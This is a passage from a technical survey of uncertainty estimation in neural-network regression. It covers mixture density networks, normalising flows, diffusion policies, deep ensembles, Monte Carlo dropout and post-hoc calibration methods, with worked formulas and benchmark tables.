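Mixtures make the correction easy, because dividing a Gaussian by a wider Gaussian gives another Gaussian. With a flat prior, a component of variance 1 and a proposal of variance 4 give a corrected variance of $1/(1-\tfrac14)=1.33$. But if the network outputs a component with variance 5, the formula gives an invalid variance of −20. Papamakarios and Murray rarely saw this and took it as a sign of bad settings. Greenberg, Nonnenmacher and Macke (2019) removed the problem in *Automatic Posterior Transformation for Likelihood-Free Inference* by building the correction into the training loss. The network then outputs the posterior itself, and training multiplies it by the ratio of proposal to prior, $\tilde p/p$, before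 comparing it with the simulated parameters.

Overfitting was a more serious danger. With only a few hundred runs per round, an ordinary MDN could become overconfident, and the parameters for the next runs would then come from its narrow proposal. Papamakarios and Murray added learned amounts of noise to the weights during training, an approximate Bayesian method that let them use all the runs for fitting.

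### Checking the posteriors, and replacing the mixture with a flow

Reliability is easier to test with a simulator, because it can generate as much new data as computing time allows, all with known parameters. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) describes a test based on this. The user draws a parameter from the prior, simulates data from it, draws 99 values from the approximate posterior for those data, and counts how many are smaller than the true parameter. If the posteriors are exact, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. If they are too narrow, the true parameter falls outside the range of the 99 draws too often, so counts of 0 and 99 occur too often.

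Like Gneiting and colleagues' climatological forecaster, a method that always returns the prior passes this test. The test also averages over all data that the prior can produce, but an MDN trained with a proposal is accurate only near $x_o$, so testing it this way means repeating the whole procedure for each simulated dataset. Papamakarios and Murray instead reported the density at the true parameters, or the distance from the exact posterior where they could calculate it.

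In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) later used coverage tests to show that every algorithm they tested could produce overconfident posteriors. Some were older methods that use no neural network, so the mixture output cannot be the only cause. Averaging several networks helped. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) restates their argument that overconfidence is a worse error in science than underconfidence, because a posterior that is too narrow can rule out the true value, while one that is too wide only fails to rule out some false ones.

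By then, many researchers had replaced the mixture with a *normalising flow*. A flow starts with a draw $z_0$ from a standard Gaussian and passes it through a series of invertible functions that depend on the input. With $z_K=y$ at the end of the series, the density is

$$\ln p(y\,|\,x)=\ln\mathcal N(z_0;0,I)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\left|\det\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial z_{k-1}}\right|$$

Each determinant measures how much a function stretches the space around the point, and stretching lowers the density there. *Sequential Neural Likelihood* (2018) used functions that make the determinants quick to compute. The training loss is still the NLL, but the user no longer has to choose a number of components, and a flow can bend one Gaussian into a curved shape that a mixture would need several components to approximate.

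Greenberg and colleagues' method works with either an MDN or a flow. On a problem whose posterior consists of two crescents, both found the crescents. On a harder problem, their method with a flow closed more than half of the gap between earlier networks that predict the parameters and the leading method of a different kind. But they had also changed the training procedure, so the improvement can't be attributed to the flow alone. *Fast likelihood-free cosmology with neural density estimators and active learning* (2019) presents both MDNs and flows as useful options. With one component, an MDN reproduces the Gaussian likelihood that many cosmologists already use.

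### Unstable training and merged components

Graves limited the derivatives at the network's outputs to between −100 and 100, and called this vital for numerical stability. The limit matters because the gradient for a component's centre divides the error by $\sigma^2$, so a small $\sigma$ can make it very large. With $\sigma = 0.01$, an error of 0.03 gives a gradient of 300. Even with the limit, some of his networks had numerical problems late in training, after they had begun to overfit.

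Unused components are harmless when the true distribution is simple. Papamakarios and Murray found that their MDNs used only one of their components for the predator and prey model, whose posterior was close to a Gaussian. For other problems, they started the mixture with several copies of the single fitted Gaussian, each changed slightly at random, so that every component began in a sensible place.

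In *mode collapse*, the harmful case, the components merge or lose their weight even though the data have several branches. This differs from one component's width collapsing onto a few targets. In *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks*, Makansi, Ilg and colleagues (2019) encountered mode collapse when predicting where pedestrians and vehicles would be a short time later. To address it, they first generated many guesses spread over the possible futures, then grouped them into a mixture.

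1. A first network outputs up to 40 guesses. Training initially moves all of them towards each observed target. It then moves only the closest guesses, in smaller and smaller numbers, until it moves only the closest one.
2. The network also learns a width for each guess, after it has learned the positions.
3. A second, small network assigns each guess $k$ to four components in shares $a_{ki}$ that sum to 1. With $m_k$ and $s_k$ for the position and width of the guess, and $K$ guesses in all, the mixture is

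$$\alpha_i=\frac1K\sum_k a_{ki},\qquad \mu_i=\frac{\sum_k a_{ki}m_k}{\sum_k a_{ki}},\qquad \sigma_i^2=\frac{\sum_k a_{ki}\big((\mu_i-m_k)^2+s_k^2\big)}{\sum_k a_{ki}}$$

4. Training fits the second network, then drops the rule about closest guesses and adjusts both networks together with the usual NLL.

The gradual narrowing in the first step matters because, if only the closest guess ever moves, one guess can settle halfway between two targets while others never move. An earlier fix also moved the other guesses slightly, but this drew them into the middle and created a false peak there. Makansi and colleagues measured the *earth mover's distance*, the work needed to reshape the predicted distribution into the true one. It was 3.94 when only the closest guess moved, 2.82 with the earlier fix and 1.89 with their method.

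They tested the complete method on a simulated street crossing, where they knew the true distribution, and on drone videos of a university campus. Lower is better throughout:

| Output | Simulation: NLL | Simulation: earth mover's distance | Drone videos: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | 26.13 | 2.43 | 9.88 |
| Histogram over image positions | 9.73 | 2.36 | 9.35 |
| MDN | 9.20 | 1.83 | 9.71 |
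| Two-stage network | 8.33 | 1.57 | 9.33 |

Makansi and colleagues also trained the ordinary MDN's positions before its widths, but it still often collapsed. The grouping step therefore seems to help beyond providing good starting weights. One likely reason is that a component's width includes the scatter of its guesses, so it cannot shrink to zero unless the guesses all coincide. However, the gain over the histogram on real videos was tiny, and the simulated test had only 54 cases. Makansi and colleagues did not report coverage.

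### Diffusion policies against recurrent mixtures

Robots often learn by imitating people, and people do the same task in different ways. To push a block from below, for example, a demonstrator may reach around it on the left or the right, but a robot that averages the two paths will run into the block. LSTM-GMM, a recurrent network with a Gaussian mixture output, was a leading method for such data.

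In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) replaced the mixture with a *diffusion model*. They add random noise to a recorded series of actions and train a network, using squared error, to predict that noise from the noisy actions and the camera images. To act, the program starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise in many small steps, which can lead to either branch. The loss does not divide by a predicted variance, so it cannot fall without limit as an MDN's can.

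The table compares LSTM-GMM with one version of the diffusion policy on simulated tasks with camera images and skilled demonstrators. The figures are success rates averaged over the last ten saved versions of each network, except for Push-T, where they are the share of the target area the block covers.

| Task | LSTM-GMM | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 96% | 100% |
| Can | 88% | 97% |
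| Square | 59% | 92% |
| Transport (two arms) | 62% | 93% |
| Tool Hang | 49% | 73% |
| Push-T | 54% | 84% |

A real robot had to push a T-shaped block into place and then move away. The diffusion policy succeeded in 95% of trials, and the best LSTM-GMM mixture policy succeeded in 20%. The mixture policy got stuck near the block in 8 of 20 trials. Chi and colleagues had left pauses in the training data, and thought that LSTM-GMM's tendency to imitate those pauses contributed to its failures.

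These large differences are between whole systems, and no run changed the output distribution alone. The diffusion policy output a series of target positions, while LSTM-GMM in the simulations chose one velocity at a time. Chi and colleagues gave each method the type of command that suited it best, and position commands made LSTM-GMM worse. The type of network also mattered. When the policies received exact object positions instead of images, two diffusion policies with different networks scored 30% and 87% on Tool Hang, compared with 31% for LSTM-GMM.

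Planning several actions together is still an advantage of diffusion. If a policy chooses left or right independently and with equal odds at each of eight steps, it picks the same side every time in only one case in 128. A mixture over the whole series would avoid this, but eight actions of seven numbers each make 56 targets, for which Williams's formula gives 1,652 outputs per component, not counting the mixture weight. In the block-pushing example, LSTM-GMM favoured one side without wavering between the two, whereas the diffusion policy used both about equally.

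On Chi and colleagues' real robot, the diffusion policy needed ten passes through the network for each plan, or about 0.1 seconds, while a mixture needs one pass. A diffusion model also provides samples instead of a formula for the density, so checking its coverage requires drawing many samples for every input. High success rates do not show that the spread of the actions is right. By 2026, papers on newer methods, such as *Going with the Flow* (2026), were using the diffusion policy as a baseline.

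### Mixture outputs in 2026

Mixtures remain practical when the target is a single number, as in Gulevskaia and colleagues' watch-time system, where one pass gives a complete density. Larger models also use them. *The (Butter)fly Dream* (2026) uses Ha and Schmidhuber's type of network as one of three models that continue short visual sequences. The sequences are in the input format of a model of the fly's visual system. Each frame has 721 values, and the network describes it with a mixture of five Gaussians that treat the values as independent within a component. A single component that included all the correlations would need 261,002 outputs. The network reads five real frames and generates the next 14 at temperatures of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. At 0.25 and 0.5, its samples are less varied than the distribution it learned.

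## 2017: deep ensembles and the split between noise and model uncertainty

In the 1990s, Heskes added two variances at each input, one for the noise and one for the uncertainty about the mean. Around 2017, two groups made this practical for deep networks. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) obtained the variance for the mean by running one network many times with random parts switched off. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues obtained it by training several networks from different starting weights.

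### A variance output combined with dropout

*Dropout* is a training technique that reduces overfitting. At each training step, the program switches off a random selection of hidden units, so the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. Users normally leave every unit on when they make predictions. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, kept dropout on and passed each input through the network $T$ times. The average $\bar\mu$ of the outputs $\mu_t$ is the prediction, and its variance is

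$$\mathrm{Var}(y)\approx\frac1\tau+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^2-\bar\mu^2$$

The constant $1/\tau$ is a noise variance that is the same for every input, and the rest is the variance between passes. Gal and Ghahramani derived this method, Monte Carlo dropout, as an approximation to Bayesian averaging over all the networks that are plausible given the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted this interpretation when users fix the dropout rate independently of the data, because a Bayesian answer must depend on the data. However, the trained weights do depend on the data, and Gal and Ghahramani found that in one type of network, rates of 0.1 and 0.2 gave almost the same uncertainty once training had converged.

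Kendall and Gal replaced the constant noise with a second output, $s=\ln\sigma^2$. For an image with $D$ pixels, the loss is

$$L=\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\Big(\tfrac12e^{-s_i}\,(y_i-\mu_i)^2+\tfrac12s_i\Big)$$

This is Nix and Weigend's loss with the same exponential variance. The factor $e^{-s_i}$ gives the same weighted regression, which Kendall and Gal called "learned loss attenuation". With dropout on, each pass gives both a mean and a variance, and the combined variance is

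$$\mathrm{Var}(y)\approx\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^2-\bar\mu^2$$

For regression, they estimated the distance to every point in a photograph, using 50 passes. They replaced the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution because absolute errors usually worked better than squared errors on images. For a Laplace distribution with scale $b$, the NLL is $|r|/b+\ln b$ plus a constant, which is lowest at $b=|r|$.

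On Make3D, a dataset of 400 training and 134 test photographs with distances from a laser scanner, adding the variance output reduced the average relative error from 0.167 to 0.149 but barely changed the RMSE, which went from 3.92 to 3.93 metres. Attenuation should have this effect if the predicted noise grows with distance, as Kendall and Gal observed, because distant points then count less in training but still dominate the RMSE. Dropout at prediction time, without the variance output, gave a relative error of 0.162 and an RMSE of 3.87 metres. Combining the two gave a relative error of 0.149 and the worst RMSE, 4.08 metres.

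Kendall and Gal also trained on parts of Make3D and applied the networks to indoor photographs from a different dataset, NYUv2:

| Training data | Test data | RMSE | Predicted noise variance | Variance between passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | – | 0.388 | 15.0 |
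| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | – | 0.461 | 4.87 |

More training data greatly reduced the variance between passes but hardly changed the predicted noise, which fits the names "epistemic" and "aleatoric". With all the training data, the two variances add up to 3.27, but the mean squared error was 15.0 (an RMSE of 3.87). If the units are the same, the predictions were badly overconfident, though the Laplace loss may have put the noise on a different scale.

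The separation was also incomplete. When Kendall and Gal modelled only one kind of uncertainty, it ranked the pixels much as the other did, and they suggested that each kind compensates when the other is missing. Dropout was slow. One pass took 150 milliseconds for an image of 640 by 480 pixels, and 50 passes often took about 50 times as long.

### The recipe for a deep ensemble

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues kept the variance output but used no dropout:

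1. Give the network two outputs, $\mu$ and $v$, and calculate the variance as $\sigma^2=\ln(1+e^v)+10^{-6}$. The first term, called *softplus*, is positive for any $v$, and the second is a floor.
2. Train the mean and the variance together on the Gaussian NLL.
3. Repeat this for five networks. Each has its own random starting weights and its own random order of the examples, and each trains on all the training data.
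4. As an option, add *adversarial training*. For each example, calculate how the loss changes with the inputs, and make a copy in which every input moves by 1% of its range in the direction that raises the loss. The copy keeps the original target, and the network trains on both. This is meant to make the predictive distribution smoother around the training points.
5. Average the five predictive distributions with equal weights.

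For very negative $v$, softplus is almost equal to the exponential that Nix and Weigend used, but for large $v$ it grows only in proportion to $v$. The floor keeps $\sigma$ above 0.001, so the loss on an example cannot fall below −6.9 (without the constant). The floor gives little protection against overconfidence, because at $\sigma=0.001$ an error of 0.1 on a new example adds 5,000 to the loss.

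The deep-ensemble recipe omits Nix and Weigend's three training phases and their separate data for fitting the variance, so the variance output learns from training errors, which underestimate the noise. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues acknowledged that maximum likelihood might overfit and suggested a Bayesian prior on the weights as an extension, but they found the plain loss satisfactory in their experiments, which used small networks and short training. For Boston housing, a dataset of 506 examples with 13 inputs, each network had 802 weights, enough to overfit if training had continued.

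One conference reviewer of the paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called the method "not significantly novel". Another wrote that its parts were well known but that, as far as they knew, nobody had applied them to predictive uncertainty. Heskes had done so twenty years earlier, and Williams had already combined networks in the same way. The second reviewer also thought it would be difficult to extend the loss to several dependent targets, but Williams had already solved that problem. The paper was new mainly in showing that such a simple method could compete with the approximate Bayesian methods of the time, on modern networks and many datasets.

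### Average noise plus disagreement

With $M$ members, the predictive distribution is a mixture of $M$ Gaussians with equal weights. Its mean $\mu_*$ is the average of the members' means. A Gaussian with mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$ has an average squared value of $\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2$. Averaging this over the members and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives the variance:

$$\sigma_*^2=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2\big)-\mu_*^2=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

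The last two sums are the average predicted noise and the disagreement between the means. Kendall and Gal's formula is the same, except that it uses repeated passes through one network instead of separate networks.

Suppose an ensemble has two members with means of 1 and 3, each with a variance of 0.25. The combined mean is 2 and the average noise is 0.25. Each member's mean is 1 away from the combined mean, so the disagreement, which is the variance of the means, is 1. The total variance is 1.25, and four fifths of it comes from disagreement. Heskes divided by one less than the number of networks, which would give a disagreement of 2 here. Dividing by the number of networks, $M$, gives the exact variance of the mixture, but with five members it underestimates the variance of the means over all possible starting weights by 20% on average.

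To make intervals easier to calculate, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance. One reviewer asked for a mathematical justification. One justification is that no other Gaussian has a lower expected NLL when the targets come from the mixture. But the single Gaussian doesn't preserve the mixture's shape. In the example, the mixture has a density of 0.11 at 2 and 0.40 at 1 and 3, whereas the Gaussian peaks at 2 with a density of 0.36. The Gaussian's 68% interval contains only 59% of the mixture's probability, and its 90% interval contains 95%.

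Losing the mixture's shape matters most when the members predict different valid answers, as in Bishop's inverse problems. If the members disagree only because the data are scarce, two peaks are no more plausible than one, and the single Gaussian may be the better forecast.

### The cubic curve and ten benchmark datasets

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues first trained networks on 20 points from $y=x^3$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. They plotted the results for five networks trained with squared error, whose variance came only from the disagreement among their predictions, for one mean-variance network, and for an ensemble of five mean-variance networks. Learning the variance improved the predicted uncertainty, and the ensemble improved it further, especially away from the training points. They gave no scores for this example. Its noise was constant, so it could not test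 whether the networks learned noise that varies with the input.

The main regression test used ten datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues followed an existing protocol, with one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 for the two largest datasets, and 40 passes through the training data. They averaged the results over 20 random splits into training and test data for most datasets, five for Protein and one for Year. They copied the dropout results from Gal and Ghahramani. Lower is better throughout:

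| Dataset | RMSE: dropout | RMSE: ensemble | NLL: dropout | NLL: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.97 | 3.28 | 2.46 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 5.23 | 6.03 | 3.04 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 1.66 | 2.09 | 1.99 | 1.38 |
| Kin8nm | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.95 | −1.20 |
| Naval | 0.01 | 0.00 | −3.80 | −5.63 |
| Power plant | 4.02 | 4.11 | 2.80 | 2.79 |
| Protein | 4.36 | 4.71 | 2.89 | 2.83 |
| Wine | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
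| Yacht | 1.11 | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.18 |
| Year | 8.85 | 8.89 | 3.59 | 3.35 |

The ensemble had better NLL on eight datasets and worse RMSE on eight. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attributed the worse RMSE to training on NLL instead of squared error.

A Gaussian with constant variance has an average NLL of at least $1.42+\ln(\mathrm{RMSE})$. On Energy, this limit is 2.16 for the ensemble's RMSE, so the ensemble could reach its NLL of 1.38 only because its variance changed with the input. Dropout's limit is 1.93 and its NLL was 1.99, which is close to the best score possible with constant variance. Most of the ensemble's advantage therefore came from predicting where errors would be large. On Power plant, the ensemble's limit is 2.83 and its NLL was 2.79, so there was little heteroscedastic noise to model.

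### Which parts of the recipe helped

In an appendix, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared the full ensemble with versions that lacked one of its parts. The table gives the NLL for seven of the datasets:

| Dataset | One network | Five networks | Five squared-error networks | Ten squared-error networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.55 | 2.41 | 17.28 | 10.61 |
| Concrete | 3.22 | 3.06 | 16.07 | 8.96 |
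| Energy | 1.61 | 1.38 | 9.54 | 6.70 |
| Kin8nm | −1.11 | −1.20 | 2.12 | 0.11 |
| Naval | −5.65 | −5.63 | −5.68 | −5.85 |
| Power plant | 2.82 | 2.79 | 35.78 | 22.04 |
| Protein | 2.87 | 2.83 | 40.98 | 25.73 |

On Energy, one mean-variance network closed more than half of the gap between dropout and the ensemble. On Naval, one network did as well as five, and squared-error networks without learned variance did slightly better, so neither averaging nor the variance output explains the ensemble's large lead over dropout there (−5.63 against −3.80). The RMSE on Naval was close to zero, and dropout's random passes likely added variance to predictions that could have been almost exact.

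The squared-error networks did badly elsewhere because their disagreement does not include the noise. On Year, their 80% intervals contained 20% of the test targets, so if the errors were Gaussian, the predicted standard deviation was about a fifth of the right size. A few networks can also agree by chance, which makes the variance very small. If the outputs at an input are independent Gaussian draws, going from five networks to ten reduces the average of $r^2/\sigma^2$ by about 40%. The NLL fell by 37% to 44% on Boston housing, Concrete, Power plant and Protein.

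On the Year dataset, the full ensemble's intervals had almost the intended coverage. This was an easy test of the noise estimate, because each network had about 9,300 weights and the dataset has 515,345 examples. In a linear model with the same number of weights and examples, training errors would underestimate the noise variance by only about 2%. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did not report coverage for the small datasets, where the risk of underestimating the noise was greater.

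Averaging improved the NLL on six of the seven datasets in the table, though by less than 0.25 each time. Some improvement is to be expected because $-\ln$ is convex, so the NLL of a mixture is never higher than the average NLL of its members. It is much lower when one member is confidently wrong and another is not. This guarantee does not extend to the single Gaussian that replaces the mixture.

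Adversarial training did not reliably help on these datasets. With a single network, it improved the NLL on Energy from 1.61 to 1.51 but worsened it on Naval from −5.65 to −4.08. The perturbed inputs keep their original targets, so they may have looked like noisy examples on Naval, which has almost no noise. Adversarial training worked better on some image classification tasks, but one reviewer called it the weakest part of the paper.

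### Was the comparison with dropout fair?

In October 2016, Gal and Ghahramani added a note that their results improved considerably when they trained for 4,000 passes through the data instead of 400. On the Energy dataset, the RMSE fell from 1.66 to 1.09 and the NLL from 1.99 to 1.72. They also corrected their standard errors, which had been 4.5 times too large. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues printed the old standard errors, which made dropout's advantage in RMSE look less certain than it was.

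Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, trained dropout networks for 4,000 passes over the training data and tuned the dropout rate and noise on held-out data. This lowered the NLL on Energy to 1.21, better than the ensemble's 1.38. On Naval it reached −4.45, still much worse than the ensemble's −5.63. The comparison favours dropout, because the ensemble had no such tuning and each of its five networks trained for only 40 passes. At prediction time, running five networks takes less computation than making 50 dropout passes through one network of the same size, though the five networks need five times as much storage.

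A better test of ensembles against dropout would have given both methods a variance output and the same amount of tuning. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did not include dropout with a variance output, which is Kendall and Gal's model. Their table therefore compares methods that differ in two ways, and the result for a single network on Energy suggests that the variance output was often the more important difference.

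### Why different starting weights were enough

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each network on a bootstrap sample, as Heskes had, and found that this made the results worse, though they gave no figures. They pointed out that each network then learns from fewer distinct examples. Models such as linear regression reach the same solution from any starting point, so the members of an ensemble disagree only if they are trained on different data. Neural networks don't need different data to disagree, because they already reach different solutions from different starting weights.

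Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the share of distinct examples and still found no benefit from the bootstrap over simpler methods, so missing examples are not the whole explanation.

In 2019, Fort and colleagues offered an explanation based on the shape of the loss, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) summarises. The loss of a deep network has many low regions, called *modes*, with high barriers between them. Networks with different starting weights end up in different modes and make different predictions. Fort and colleagues also examined networks saved at different points of one training run and networks sampled from the space around that run. These networks' weights often differed considerably, but their predictions were similar. Approximate Bayesian methods that describe only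 one mode therefore miss much of the variety that an ensemble gets from five separate runs.

Wilson and Izmailov later interpreted an ensemble as an approximate Bayesian average over several modes, but random starting weights do not guarantee that the members represent each mode in proportion to its probability. Pearce and colleagues brought the method closer to Bayesian inference by drawing a set of weights from the prior for each member and penalising movement away from it. Training compute rises in proportion to the number of members, and five remains a common choice because each further member helps less. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* argues that one larger network can provide the same benefits for uncertainty.

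### Errors that the members share

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much uncertainty an ensemble misses when every member trains on the same data, using four classification tasks. They trained one ensemble on the full data and others on resampled versions, which kept every example but gave each a random weight. They then separated the uncertainty due to random training from the uncertainty due to resampling the data. The uncertainty from resampling was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as that from random training. An ordinary ensemble's estimate was 0.83 to 0.94 times the part from random training, so it included roughly 54% to 78% of the two parts combined. The share was lowest for the smallest dataset, a set of 900 images of skin lesions.

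*Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) describes the missing part for regression with a simple model. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) writes each member's prediction as

$$\hat f_i(x)=f(x)+\varepsilon_{\text{classical}}+\varepsilon_{\text{optim},i}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{classical}}$ comes from the noise in the training targets and is the same for every member, while $\varepsilon_{\text{optim},i}$ comes from random training. Averaging $M$ members divides the variance of the random part by $M$ but leaves the shared part unchanged. If both variances are 1 and there are five members, the average has an error variance of $1+\tfrac15=1.2$. The expected disagreement is 0.8, and it would still be 0.8 if the shared variance were 10. The proposed remedy repeats a small part of each member's training on new data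 to estimate the shared part.

Ensemble members can also share errors unrelated to noise, as Heskes had acknowledged for bootstrap networks. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly at small $x$ and is smooth at large $x$. The noise had standard deviation $x^2$, which is only 0.04 at $x=0.2$. Regularisation made all the networks smooth out the oscillations there in a similar way. The networks therefore disagreed little, and their variance outputs included the misfit as well as the noise, as in Nix and Weigend's laser series.

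The total variance can still be about right in such a case, but the split between noise and model uncertainty misleads anyone deciding whether to collect more data. In Jiménez and colleagues' example, most of the ensemble's uncertainty at small $x$ appeared as noise, although more data and a less restricted network would have removed that uncertainty.

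## 2018 to 2026: calibration on data like the training data

The networks in a deep ensemble learn their variances from training errors, which are usually smaller than errors on new data. From 2018, several groups corrected the predictive distributions of trained networks without retraining them, preferably using held-out data from the same source as the training data.

### Matching stated probabilities to observed frequencies

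Suppose a network names a value for each of 100 new inputs and gives the target a 95% chance of falling below it, but only 80 of the targets do. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, proposed relabelling those values as 80% points. Let $F(y\,|\,x)$ be the predicted probability of a target no greater than $y$. For each of $n$ held-out examples, the user calculates $u_i=F(y_i\,|\,x_i)$, then replaces every predicted probability by the share of examples with a $u_i$ at or below it:

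$$R(p)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{u_i\le p\},\qquad F'(y\,|\,x)=R\big(F(y\,|\,x)\big)$$

For a calibrated model, the $u_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $R(p)$ is close to $p$ and the correction changes little. Kuleshov and colleagues fitted $R$ by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases.

Kuleshov and colleagues tested recalibration on eight UCI datasets of 194 to 8,192 examples. They measured calibration error by summing the squared gaps between predicted and observed probabilities. For a network with Monte Carlo dropout, recalibration reduced this error on every dataset and lowered the average from 0.125 to 0.030. Deep ensembles, which they did not recalibrate, averaged 0.126. The comparison shows that a correction requiring little compute can improve calibration more than training five networks does, but it does not show that ensembles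 are a worse starting point for recalibration.

Kuleshov and colleagues advised fitting $R$ on separate data, but in these experiments they fitted it on the training set and saw no significant overfitting. Their networks trained with half the hidden units switched off at each step, which probably kept the training errors from becoming much too small.

They also simulated a shop that orders perishable goods using sales forecasts. The shop earned \$61,690 with recalibrated forecasts and \$60,894 with a deep ensemble. They gave no figure for the same forecasts without recalibration, so the benefit of recalibration is unknown.

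### One factor for every variance

Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, proposed a simpler correction, which multiplies every predicted standard deviation by the same number. This is variance scaling, with the variances multiplied by the square of that number, $k$. To find $k$, insert $k\sigma_i^2$ into the Gaussian NLL for the held-out examples and set the derivative to zero:

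$$L(k)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\tfrac12\ln(k\sigma_i^2)+\frac{r_i^2}{2k\sigma_i^2}\right),\qquad \frac{dL}{dk}=\frac{n}{2k}-\frac{1}{2k^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}=0$$

$$k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The best factor for scaling the variances is the average ratio of squared error to predicted variance. If three held-out errors are 1, 2 and 3, and the predicted standard deviations are 1, 1 and 2, the ratios are 1, 4 and 2.25. Their average is 2.42, so every standard deviation is multiplied by the square root of 2.42, or about 1.55. The predicted means and the order of the inputs from most to least certain stay the same.

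Substituting $k$ back into the loss shows that scaling lowers the average held-out NLL by $\tfrac12(k-1-\ln k)$, which is 0.04 when $k=1.44$ and 47 when $k=100$. A few very small variances can make $k$ large on their own. If 99 examples have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 10,000, $k$ is 101, and scaling makes the 99 good intervals ten times too wide.

Levi and colleagues tested the method on a network that draws boxes around objects in photographs. They trained it on a general collection of images, froze it, and trained a variance output on the same images. They then fitted the scaling factors on about 6,000 road scenes from another collection and tested on about 1,500 more. The fitted factors increased the standard deviations by only 10% to 20%. By 2026, researchers had found that unscaled variances can fail badly in large networks.

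To measure calibration, they compared predicted and actual errors in bins of similar predicted variance. The table gives the average relative gap:

| Box measurement | Before | Variance scaling | Kuleshov and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 11.2% |

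A single factor therefore worked about as well as a whole curve. Because the two image collections differ, the factor had to correct for that difference as well as for the small training errors.

### Calibrated on average but wrong for each input

Levi and colleagues' main objection was that Kuleshov and colleagues' definition of calibration averages over all inputs. They showed that variances unrelated to the errors can satisfy it perfectly. In one example, every target is drawn from a standard Gaussian, and every forecast is a Cauchy distribution (bell-shaped with very heavy tails) centred at 0 with width $|z|$, where $z$ is a separate draw from a standard Gaussian. The ratio of two independent standard Gaussian draws follows a standard Cauchy distribution, so the values $u_i$ are spread exactly evenly. Intervals at every confidence level therefore have the right coverage, although their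 widths are random.

Levi and colleagues found the same result in an experiment. The noise in the data had standard deviations between 0.1 and 1, but they assigned each prediction a random standard deviation between 1 and 10. After recalibration on 6,000 held-out examples, the stated and observed probabilities matched almost perfectly. But the binned comparison showed that examples with larger predicted variances did not have larger errors.

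This matters even when the widths are not random. Suppose that the predicted mean is exact, and that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 for half of the inputs and 3 for the other half. An interval extending 4.93 either side of the mean covers almost 100% of the targets in the low-noise half and 90% in the high-noise half, which is 95% overall. Someone who only uses predictions from the high-noise half will find 10% of targets outside the interval, twice the intended 5%. Half-widths of 1.96 and 5.88 would give 95% coverage in each half. They average 3.92, so the intervals would also be a fifth narrower on average.

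This model would pass the binned comparison because its constant variance of 5 equals the overall mean squared error, $(1+9)/2$. Levi and colleagues therefore recommended also reporting how much the predicted standard deviations vary. A proper score does distinguish the constant variance from the correct ones, with an average NLL, omitting the additive constant, of 1.30 for the former and 1.05 for the latter.

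Neither correction can supply the missing information. Variance scaling preserves the ratio between any two predicted variances, and Kuleshov and colleagues' curve changes identical forecasts in the same way. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021) used a more flexible correction to pursue a stricter goal, which is that the targets for all inputs given the same forecast should follow the distribution it predicts. But Gneiting and colleagues' climatological forecaster, which ignores the inputs, meets even this standard.

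### Fifty-seven tabular datasets

Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, compared methods for correcting calibration on 57 tabular datasets with 135 to 50,000 training examples each. They used 65% of each dataset for training, 10% to decide when to stop training, 15% for recalibration and 10% for testing, and repeated this with five random splits. Most of their networks had three hidden layers and predicted a mixture of three Gaussians. They measured calibration by the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities.

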